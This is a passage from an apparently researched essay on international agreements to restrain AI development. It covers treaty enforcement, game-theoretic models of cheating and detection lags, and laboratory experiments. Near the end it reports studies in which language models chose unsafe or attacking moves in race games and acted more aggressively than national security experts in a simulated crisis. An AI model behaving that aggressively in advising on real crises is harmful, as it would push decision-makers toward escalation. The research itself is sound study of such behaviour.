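An outsider can also break up an agreement without building anything dangerous. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways this could happen. Companies outside the agreement avoid compliance costs, so they can undercut companies inside, which then lobby their governments against membership. Researchers may move abroad, and because few people can advance the most capable AI, losing even a handful could matter. A member might secretly send forbidden research to a country that inspectors cannot enter. Members also have to pay to monitor outsiders, a cost that falls most heavily on small countries and on the first to join. And if a member with its own chips sees an outsider racing and doubts that anyone can stop it, the member may race too.

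One departure can then lead to others. Imagine ten states, one of which never joins. A second will leave if one state is outside, a third if two are outside, and so on. The second state therefore leaves, then the third, until nobody is left. If the second state instead tolerates one outsider but not two, nobody leaves and the agreement keeps nine members, even though the average member's commitment is almost the same as before.

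Punishing a defector also becomes harder as membership grows, as Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Members have to deter defection themselves, and a threat deters only if it is both severe and credible. Suppose that a state loses 5 by showing restraint, but its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. If two states both show restraint, each gains 1 overall. If one stops, the other would lose 2 by continuing, so it will stop too. Each state can therefore believe the other's threat to stop if it defects.

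If ten states all show restraint, each gets 25. If one stops, it gets 27 and the other nine still get 22 each. The nine could punish it by abandoning restraint too, but then every state would get nothing, so the defector has little reason to believe they would. Barrett points out that other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, after the United States refused to ratify it.

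That example follows the sum rule. With superintelligence, a threat to resume racing might be easy to believe, because one racer could destroy most of the value of everyone else's restraint. But carrying out the threat would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so members would need a way to punish a defector without racing themselves.

### Thresholds, payments and trade

A treaty can include a minimum-participation clause, which delays its obligations until enough states have joined, so that early signatories don't have to restrain themselves alone. The clause can also discourage free-riding. If the ten-state agreement takes effect only when all ten have joined, a state that refuses gets nothing instead of 25. But the other nine would still rather go ahead without it and get 22 each, so the holdout may expect them to drop the clause. A high threshold also gives bargaining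 power to the last states needed. After the United States refused to ratify it, the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia.

Members can also pay reluctant states to join. Barrett argues that differences between countries can make cooperation easier, because those that gain most can compensate those that gain little. In the example where departures spread, it would be enough to pay the second state to stay in the agreement despite one outsider. But payments may encourage other members to threaten to leave.

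The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and includes restrictions on trade. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Richer members later agreed to help poorer ones with the costs.

The trade restrictions targeted non-parties. The original text, reproduced in *Article 4* by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty within one year of its start. From 1993, developing-country members also could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties. Amendments in UNEP's later version of *Article 4* extended the import bans to more chemicals.

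A country outside the treaty could still make the chemicals, but it lost another market each time one of its customers joined. Staying out therefore cost little at first but a great deal once most of its trading partners were members. The trade restrictions were also a more credible punishment than a threat to resume damaging the ozone layer, because members could stop buying from a non-party without harming the atmosphere. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

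Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of this success. He contrasts the Montreal Protocol with Kyoto, which set limits for only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) calls this account plausible but incomplete. Ozone-destroying CFCs had effective and fairly cheap substitutes, while the alternatives to fossil fuels cost much more. Countries may have joined the Montreal Protocol partly because complying cost them so little.

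An AI agreement would probably require more of governments than the ozone treaty did. A government that believed superintelligence would bring it wealth or military dominance would not accept today's AI as a substitute. Trade restrictions could be more powerful, though, because a state outside the agreement that could not buy advanced chips would lose the means to build the technology as well as the chance to sell it. The threshold for participation would also have to be higher. Ozone damage depends on total emissions, so a treaty covering two thirds of consumption could do a lot of good, but a ban on superintelligence that covered two thirds of the world's compute might leave out the state that goes on to build it.

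Some proposals for AI already follow the Montreal approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes a plan for an international organisation to certify that states meet common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, which could be a strong incentive to join if the United States and China both took part. The review also suggests sharing AI resources with countries that are not at the forefront of development.

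### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines incentives, trade restrictions and the threat of force. The United States and China would lead it. Members would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities open to inspection. Countries outside the agreement would not be allowed to own such clusters, and members would normally refuse to sell those countries AI chips or the equipment to make them. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues say members could stop this too if necessary.

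The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes an agreement that would offer members access to shared computing power, and give poorer members technical assistance and help with costs. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. Researchers who moved to such a country to do prohibited work would risk arrest.

If these measures failed and there was credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against that state, whether or not it was a member. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. Any force would have to be proportionate, and the draft forbids using it to take territory or change a government. A member that wanted to leave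 would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

The draft thus turns Yudkowsky's call for air strikes on rogue data centres into treaty language. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to limit its use. But a non-party under attack would not have agreed to those limits, or to the members' promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. The draft also bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It would take a very broad reading to count training an AI model as an armed attack.

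The threat of force could also make outsiders more dangerous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, share Mueller's concern that even a mistaken fear of a rival's AI could provoke an attack, and suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing restraint. Under the MIRI draft, a member could make the same mistake about an outsider's project. An outsider that expected an attack would have reason to hide its data centres or seek nuclear weapons to protect them.

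Force would also be least useful against the most capable states. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Surprise inspections would need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own facilities, although both would continue to gather intelligence on each other. Either could also block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

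Enforcement against weaker states has a mixed record. Scher and colleagues cite the reported American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, as precedents for Protective Actions. They acknowledge that these precedents show only that states are willing to take such measures, not that the measures work. North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions.

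## Models of lasting agreements and how fast cheating must be caught

States can punish a defector by giving up their own restraint, as well as with air strikes and trade bans. The threat to give up restraint has no effect in a game that two states play only once. If they choose again every year, a state tempted to cheat has to consider how its rival will behave afterwards.

### Why repetition can sustain restraint

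Suppose two states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a state gets *T* = 5 for cheating a restrained partner, *R* = 3 if both show restraint and *P* = 1 if both defect. Each state shows restraint until it catches the other cheating, then defects for good, a strategy called grim trigger. A state that cheats gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round.

How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, *d*, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and the relationship might end. If *d* is 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30 (3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on), while cheating for one round and then racing forever is worth 14.

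Joint defection in every round is still a Nash equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Repetition can't sustain restraint if both states know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished later for cheating in that round, so both will cheat. Because they will cheat in the last round regardless, the threat of punishment then can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As Abraham and colleagues note, restraint requires an unlimited or unknown number of rounds.

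### How long cheating can stay hidden

The example assumes that the other state responds after one round. Let *k* be the number of rounds for which a state can cheat before the other responds. The cheater gets *T* in each of those rounds and *P* in every round after them, which is worth

*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) + *d*ᵏ*P*/(1 − *d*).

Permanent restraint is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). It is at least as good as cheating when

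*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, restraint remains worthwhile with a lag of six rounds but not seven. Changing one number at a time shows what gives inspectors more time.

| Change to the example | Longest lag that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| **None** | 6 rounds |
| **States care more about the future (*d* = 0.95)** | 13 rounds |
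| **States care less about the future (*d* = 0.8)** | 3 rounds |
| **Cheating pays 10 instead of 5** | 2 rounds |
| **A joint race pays −5 instead of 1** | 15 rounds |

The lag in this formula lasts until the other state responds, so it includes the time taken to detect the cheating and any months that governments then spend arguing over ambiguous evidence.

The formula also assumes that punishment takes away everything the cheater gained, which may not be true for AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what AI policy can learn from arms control, points out that catching a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model is too late to serve as a warning. If the cheater keeps some of its advantage and gets 2 in each later round instead of 1, the longest tolerable lag falls from six rounds to three. If it gets 3, as much as it had under the agreement, no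 response is fast enough to deter cheating.

Slow detection also requires longer punishment. In the original example, two rounds of joint defection are enough to deter cheating if the other state responds after one round. If it responds after three rounds, the punishment must last five, and if it responds after six, the punishment must last 21. Long punishments are dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. With a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, an agreement that ends permanently at the first alarm will probably be over within 35 rounds. Faster detection lets states punish briefly and return to the agreement.

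### When AGI ends the game

The ordinary repeated game is seriously flawed as a model of AI because the arrival of AGI might permanently decide the contest. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a second version of their model, in which countries choose a pace of development in each round until one of them builds AGI. The chance that nobody builds it in a given round is *p*. In each round without AGI, both countries receive an interim payoff from the AI they already have. That payoff is *C* for each country if both hold back, and *F* for a country that races alone.

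In the simplest case, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*)((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

The second bracket on the left is what a country gains by racing when AGI arrives, after subtracting the shared risk *c*. The right side is what it gains by holding back in each interim round. With the earlier numbers, where the prize term is 2 and *c* is 1, racing gains 1 at the end. If *p* is 0.9, there are nine interim rounds on average, so the gain from holding back needs to be only 0.11 per round to offset this. If *p* is 0.5, there is one interim round on average, and the gain needs to be 1. An agreement that worked while AGI was distant can therefore fail as AGI gets closer, even if nobody has changed their mind about the risks.

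The opposite happens when governments fear the race more. If *c* is 3, a state that races loses 1 when AGI arrives. Restraint then holds even if racing is slightly better for each state in the meantime, and that advantage can be larger without breaking the agreement as AGI approaches. So a short timeline weakens an agreement only if the members think the prize is worth the danger.

Restraint might not benefit a country more than racing in the meantime, because a country that raced would probably have better AI products to sell. That would make *F* larger than *C*, though trade restrictions on the racer could narrow the gap.

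Abraham and colleagues also consider grim trigger, under which a country that races has a head start of one round before the other joins in. Suppose for simplicity that interim payoffs are the same whatever the countries do. Racing first then brings the prize term only if AGI arrives during the head start, but it creates the shared risk in any case. If the head start lasts *k* rounds, the chance that AGI arrives in time is 1 − *p*ᵏ, and restraint is better when

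*c* > (1 − *p*ᵏ)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With *c* at 1, a prize term of 2 and *p* at 0.9, restraint again keeps its advantage with a lag of up to six rounds. The limit drops to three rounds when *p* is 0.8, and when *p* is 0.5, even a one-round lag removes the advantage. If a round lasts three months, the time available for detection and response shrinks from 18 months to nine and then to less than three.

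These figures are probably too generous. The model keeps *p* the same whether countries race or not, but a secret race would presumably bring AGI closer and leave the other country less time to respond.

### The odds of winning after cheating

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips with built-in security devices that could prove what the chips had been used for or block forbidden uses. They instead calculate how likely a cheater must be to win before cheating is worthwhile, without including the length of the lag.

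They give joint restraint a value of 1. *U(W)* is the value of winning a race, *P(doom)* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *P(W|D)* is the chance that the first state to defect would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Restraint is stable when

*U(W)*(1 − *P(doom)*)*P(W|D)* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the first defector's chance of winning must stay below 74 per cent for the agreement to hold. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep it below that, because if a rival responded at once, the cheater's odds would be only slightly better than even.

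The model of Abraham and colleagues can convert those odds into a limit on how long the response can take. Suppose the cheater has a 90 per cent chance of winning if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and a 50 per cent chance if it arrives later. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, the cheater's overall chance stays below 74 per cent if the response takes eight rounds but not if it takes nine.

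Aarne and Petrie misstate when detection stops mattering. They write that restraint is stable, whatever the cheater's odds of winning, once *P(doom)* exceeds 1/*U(W)*. But if the cheater is certain to win, *P(W|D)* is 1, and their inequality requires *P(doom)* to exceed 1 − 1/*U(W)*. The correct threshold is therefore 33 per cent rather than 67 per cent if winning is worth 1.5, and 75 per cent rather than 25 per cent if it is worth 4. Because their threshold falls as winning becomes more valuable, when it should rise, their rule makes agreements look safest when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

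The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie set this at 1.5, a compromise between states that mostly want to keep what they have and states that want as much territory and wealth as possible, for which winning might be worth 2 to 10. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and winning is worth more than about 2.2, a state would rather race with even odds than keep the agreement, so better inspections can't save it.

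They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to other humans than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the cheater's chance of winning must stay below 61 per cent instead of 74 per cent. A state that is already ahead may also see no reason to sign. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would prefer restraint only if the risk of catastrophe were above 17 per cent, although its rival could offer concessions.

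Under an agreement that relies on inspection alone, states keep large amounts of compute that they could turn to forbidden work at any moment. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that if the agreement collapsed, a very fast and dangerous race could follow. Chips that blocked forbidden work would prevent such a sudden breakout, but a state that secretly found a way round the block could race ahead while its rivals were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that inspection alone would probably be more stable, because rivals could respond at once with their own chips, which helps deter a breakout. This reasoning fails if a few hours of forbidden computing would be decisive, which they consider implausible.

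### Agreeing on terms

All these models assume that the terms of an agreement are already settled. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states usually have to solve two problems. They must first choose among several possible agreements that favour different states, and then enforce the one they chose. For instance, freezing each country's compute at its current level would favour whichever country was ahead, while an equal ceiling would favour the one behind.

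His model of enforcement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a detection lag, and it gives the same inequality as above in continuous time. In this model, one-sided terms are harder to enforce. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 2 a year, each state loses 1 a year in a race, and states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. If they split the agreement's yearly benefit of 1 equally, the agreement holds as long as cheating is detected within 6.9 years. If one gets 0.8 and the other 0.2, the limit falls to 5.1 years, because the state with the worse deal loses less if the agreement ends.

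Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to settle its terms. Each holds out for the terms it prefers, and both bear the cost of having no agreement until one gives in. States that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat, but agreement can take longer because they also have more reason to hold out for terms they may have to live with for decades. In an example from Fearon, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one. If leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the average wait for an agreement is one year when bargaining is at its least efficient. If they discount it by 2 per cent, his formula gives five years. The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon accepts that states able to offer compromises might agree sooner.

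A state may also expect its bargaining position to get worse. In a model by the political scientist Tingley, the more such a state values the future, the more reason it has to fight now, because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its greater strength later. A country falling behind in AI could be in this position.

Fearon also warns that the historical record can make fear of cheating look less important than it is. Governments that expect cheating to ruin an agreement have little reason to negotiate seriously, so they may sign something vague or not negotiate at all. The serious negotiations that historians study are therefore mostly ones in which governments already thought enforcement was possible. Even if those negotiations broke down over terms, fear of cheating may have prevented many others from starting.

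### Why good compliance can mislead

The agreements that states sign are also a biased sample. Some scholars of international law observed that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than clear rules and practical help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require so little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

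One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In an example using this measure, two countries have tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

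Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in real treaties. The 1979 SALT II agreement, for example, allowed the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cite early research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly required cuts that polluters were already willing to make, which casts doubt on how much its trade restrictions achieved at first. They accept that some later arms treaties made deep cuts with little enforcement, but suspect that the collapse of the Soviet Union explains much of this.

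A record of compliance with an AI agreement means little without an estimate of what states would otherwise have done. If governments agreed to ban training runs ten times larger than any that developers were planning, everyone could comply for years. This would be poor evidence that they would keep a limit that held back their best laboratories.

### Inspections that reveal too much

More intrusive inspections could detect cheating sooner, but states often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

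Suppose one of two rival states will keep its promises only if inspectors have at least a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation. If inspections would reveal too much for its security only once that chance reached 80 per cent, an agreement is possible. If they would reveal too much at 60 per cent, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. A technology that is small, quick to build or hard to tell from civilian equipment raises the chance of detection that an agreement needs, while secrets kept near the inspected site lower the level at which inspections reveal too much. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its banned weapons because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

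Without this conflict between transparency and security, an agreement is always possible in their model, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slower state would face the same danger without an agreement, so a well-monitored one makes it no worse off. This is a good answer to the claim that AI moves too fast for treaties. But the argument assumes that restraint doesn't slow the response. A state that had dismantled its chip clusters or let its research teams break up would take longer to catch up with a cheater than one that had never stopped.

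Daley applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors would rely partly on records of how a country uses its chips, which could also reveal how fast it can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help spies interpret the same records, including old ones. A state that feared this would release less, which would leave its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, unless it confirmed compliance without revealing much else.

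### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A more attractive agreement can last even if cheating is detected more slowly. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. No outside authority has to enforce the bargain, because each country can stop doing its part if the other stops.

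In the first repeated game above, suppose that shared technology raises the value of restraint from 3 to 4 for the country that is behind. That country would then keep the agreement with a detection lag of up to 13 rounds, rather than six. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, sharing would raise *C*, the interim payoff from restraint. Sharing gives a government a reason to hold back even if it doubts that AGI is dangerous.

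Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A country that is almost level may have too good a chance of winning to give up, and sharing discoveries with it might help it overtake the leader. A country that is far behind may pose so little threat that the leader has no reason to share with it. The leader also can't take back what it has shared, so its only threat is to withhold future discoveries. That threat weakens as the other country catches up.

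### Conditions that evidence can test

Together, these models suggest several conditions for lasting restraint, which experiments and the historical record can test:

- Governments value joint restraint more than their chance of winning a race, after allowing for the danger.
- Other states detect a violation and respond before the cheater gains an advantage that it can keep.
- The response costs the cheater more than it gained, and the other states are willing to carry it out.
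- Members expect the agreement to matter for a long time, and those that think the prize is worth the risk do not believe AGI is close.
- Restraint brings benefits in the meantime, such as trade or shared technology, that a racing state would lose.
- Inspections reveal enough to deter cheating without exposing secrets that a rival could exploit.
- The states can settle on terms that neither side expects to improve much by waiting.
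- States keep limits that require them to give up something they would otherwise have done.

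## Laboratory experiments, war games and surveys

The conditions at the end of the last section assume that players know their payoffs and reason well. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, pay people accordingly and test whether they behave as the models predict.

### Fear without temptation

Some games isolate the fear of being let down because nobody in them can gain by cheating. In one, from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Under the weakest-link rule, each student's pay depended on their own effort and the lowest effort in the group. Each student earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

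This game is a trust dilemma with many players, since a student whose group all chose an effort of 7 would only lose by choosing less. Yet in every large group, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Students who played in fixed pairs mostly reached 7.

The payoffs show why group size matters so much. For a student deciding between 7 and 1, choosing 7 pays better on average only if the chance that everybody else will choose 7 is at least 50 per cent. A student in a pair therefore needs to be 50 per cent sure of one person, while a student in a group of 15 needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes the pattern to the players' uncertainty about one another.

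The students could not talk, though, and governments can.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to buy chips for a common pot. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pot fell short of a threshold, a catastrophe cost every member about €15. A separate fund of €20 kept anyone from going home in debt. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

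Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that a spinning wheel would later set it between 100 and 200. The loss was either exactly €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Size of the loss** | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
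| **Threshold** | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both** | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 98 per cent of the students gave at least what they had pledged. Only two groups failed, each because one member gave far less than promised, which was enough to bring catastrophe on the other nine. With an unknown threshold, most students broke their pledges, and 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it.

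The reason is that an unknown threshold turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is 150 and the others will supply 135 chips, a student who withholds the last 15 saves €6 but loses more than €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip's ordinary benefit adds €0.05. The whole group therefore gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the student who buys it gets back only €0.20.

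Better science would help only if it greatly narrowed the range of possible tipping points. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tests a prediction that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is below a certain level and fails when it is above it. With the payoffs of the first experiment, the range would have to shrink from 100 chips to about 16 before a student would gain by buying the last €1 chip.

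This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to build superintelligence. A treaty can set an exact limit on training runs, but governments will know that a run slightly over the limit probably won't cause a disaster. The experiment is more reassuring about disagreements over how bad the disaster would be, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. But the students all knew that a disaster would cost them at least €10, so this result may not apply to a government that doubts there is any danger.

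### Practice, and the cost of being cheated

The students in Magdeburg played once. There is far more evidence on repeated games. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, two people played together for a random number of rounds and then moved on to new partners, so they gained experience.

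The next table shows the share of players who cooperated in the first round with a new partner. Its last row uses a stricter test than equilibrium. Under this test, cooperating must be the better choice even when the partner is equally likely to defect forever or to cooperate until cheated.

| | First partner | Seventh partner | Fifteenth partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
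| **Cooperation is an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation also passes the stricter test** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

As the theory of repeated games predicts, the prospect of future dealings supports cooperation, but only about half of players try to cooperate where cooperation is possible. The share who cooperated ranged from almost none to almost all across experimental treatments.

One cause of this variation is the payoff to the player who is cheated, which the last section's formula for detection lags leaves out. In the example there, a cheater got 5, and each player got 3 from joint restraint and 1 from joint defection. If cheating is detected after one round, restraint is an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 0.5, whatever the victim gets. The stricter test requires a discount factor of at least 0.6 if the victim gets 0, and at least 0.9 if the victim gets −15.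 In a treatment with losses on that relative scale, cooperation was very low even though it was an equilibrium. So if states fear permanent defeat by a rival's AI, few may join an agreement that meets only the equilibrium condition.

The effect of practice also makes these results harder to apply to AI. New players respond only weakly to the expected length of the game. Using the payoffs from one early experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent adds 14 percentage points to the rate of cooperation with a player's first partner, but 61 points with the fifteenth. Governments have decades of practice with arms treaties but none with a race to superintelligence, which they could probably run only once.

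### Forgiving mistakes

Players in those experiments always saw correctly what their partner had chosen. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, added mistakes to the game. Its 384 subjects at Harvard earned $22 on average. After each round, a pair had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, so a game lasted about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight, so a player who always meant to cooperate would defect by accident about once per game. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one, so they couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

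People cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 32 per cent where it was not. After a partner's first defection, they went on cooperating 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Many successful players waited for a second or third defection before they retaliated, and many tried to restore cooperation afterwards. People who always defected did poorly where cooperation was an equilibrium. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded.

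A low error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. With the most generous payoffs, cooperation was 78 per cent without errors and 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in 16, but it fell to 59 per cent when the computer reversed one in eight. This is evidence against designing treaties to end at the first apparent violation, at least if the members can safely wait. In the laboratory, a player who overlooked a defection lost a few cents and could respond in the next round. Under an AI treaty, waiting for a third violation would be reckless if the first might produce superintelligence.

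The experiment also covers only one kind of mistake, in which a move is reversed and actually hurts the partner, much as an accidental breach of a treaty would. It does not cover an inspector falsely reporting a violation. That is a different problem, because the accused state knows it is innocent and may see the punishment as an attack.

Experiments with students playing for small sums can't show how often governments would cooperate, because the students don't answer to a parliament or an army and no one dies if they guess wrong. But the experiments can show which features of a game make cooperation more or less likely, because the researcher changes one feature and holds the rest constant. Features that prevent cooperation between students with little to lose, such as an unknown threshold, deserve serious attention in treaty design.

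### People in an AI race

A newer experiment presents the choice as a technology race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the play of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front won a prize of 100 points, but it could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of its moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

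The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. The rival's last move predicted unsafe play, while a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that players who were ahead tended to play more safely. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that neither shows cause and effect.

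The rules may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A company that does the same ties for first place and earns 59 points. If it makes one unsafe move, it wins outright, and its chance of a setback is small because the other eight moves were safe. Its expected payoff rises to about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and about 99 when it is 90 per cent, so the higher risk barely reduces the value of a small lead. Few people would work this out exactly, but they could see that a lead of half a step was enough to win.

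The danger in this game also falls only on a company that wins or ties, whereas a disaster in the models of AGI races harms both sides. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how rivals react to each other than of whether shared danger would restrain them. The players' reactions fit a trust dilemma.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also given such games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These experiments are cheap to run, but they provide evidence about the models, not about people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players in the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The results of such experiments therefore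 depend heavily on which model is used. Most of the models also kept largely to a few patterns of play, while the people showed all eleven patterns that the researchers identified. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its games fitted none of the eleven.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may do better, but a plausible move is poor evidence that any model has understood its situation.

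Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing. The payoffs ranked outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the first attack ended the game. Because nobody could punish the attacker later, the game was closer to a race that AGI would settle permanently than to an ordinary repeated game. When two players played without a known final round, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round. The figure fell to 42.5 per cent when the models could exchange public messages, and rose to 100 per cent when they knew there would be exactly ten rounds.

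Adding a third player raised the share of games in which at least one player attacked from 65 to 81 per cent. Part of that rise comes from having one more player who could attack, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that larger agreements are more fragile. If each player had the same independent chance of attacking as in the two-player games, a third player would raise the share to 79 per cent even if no one became more suspicious.

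Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave like the models, and a comparison with experts gives another reason not to assume they would. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected what the models did. These findings would matter directly if governments took advice from such models in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do without them.

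### War games

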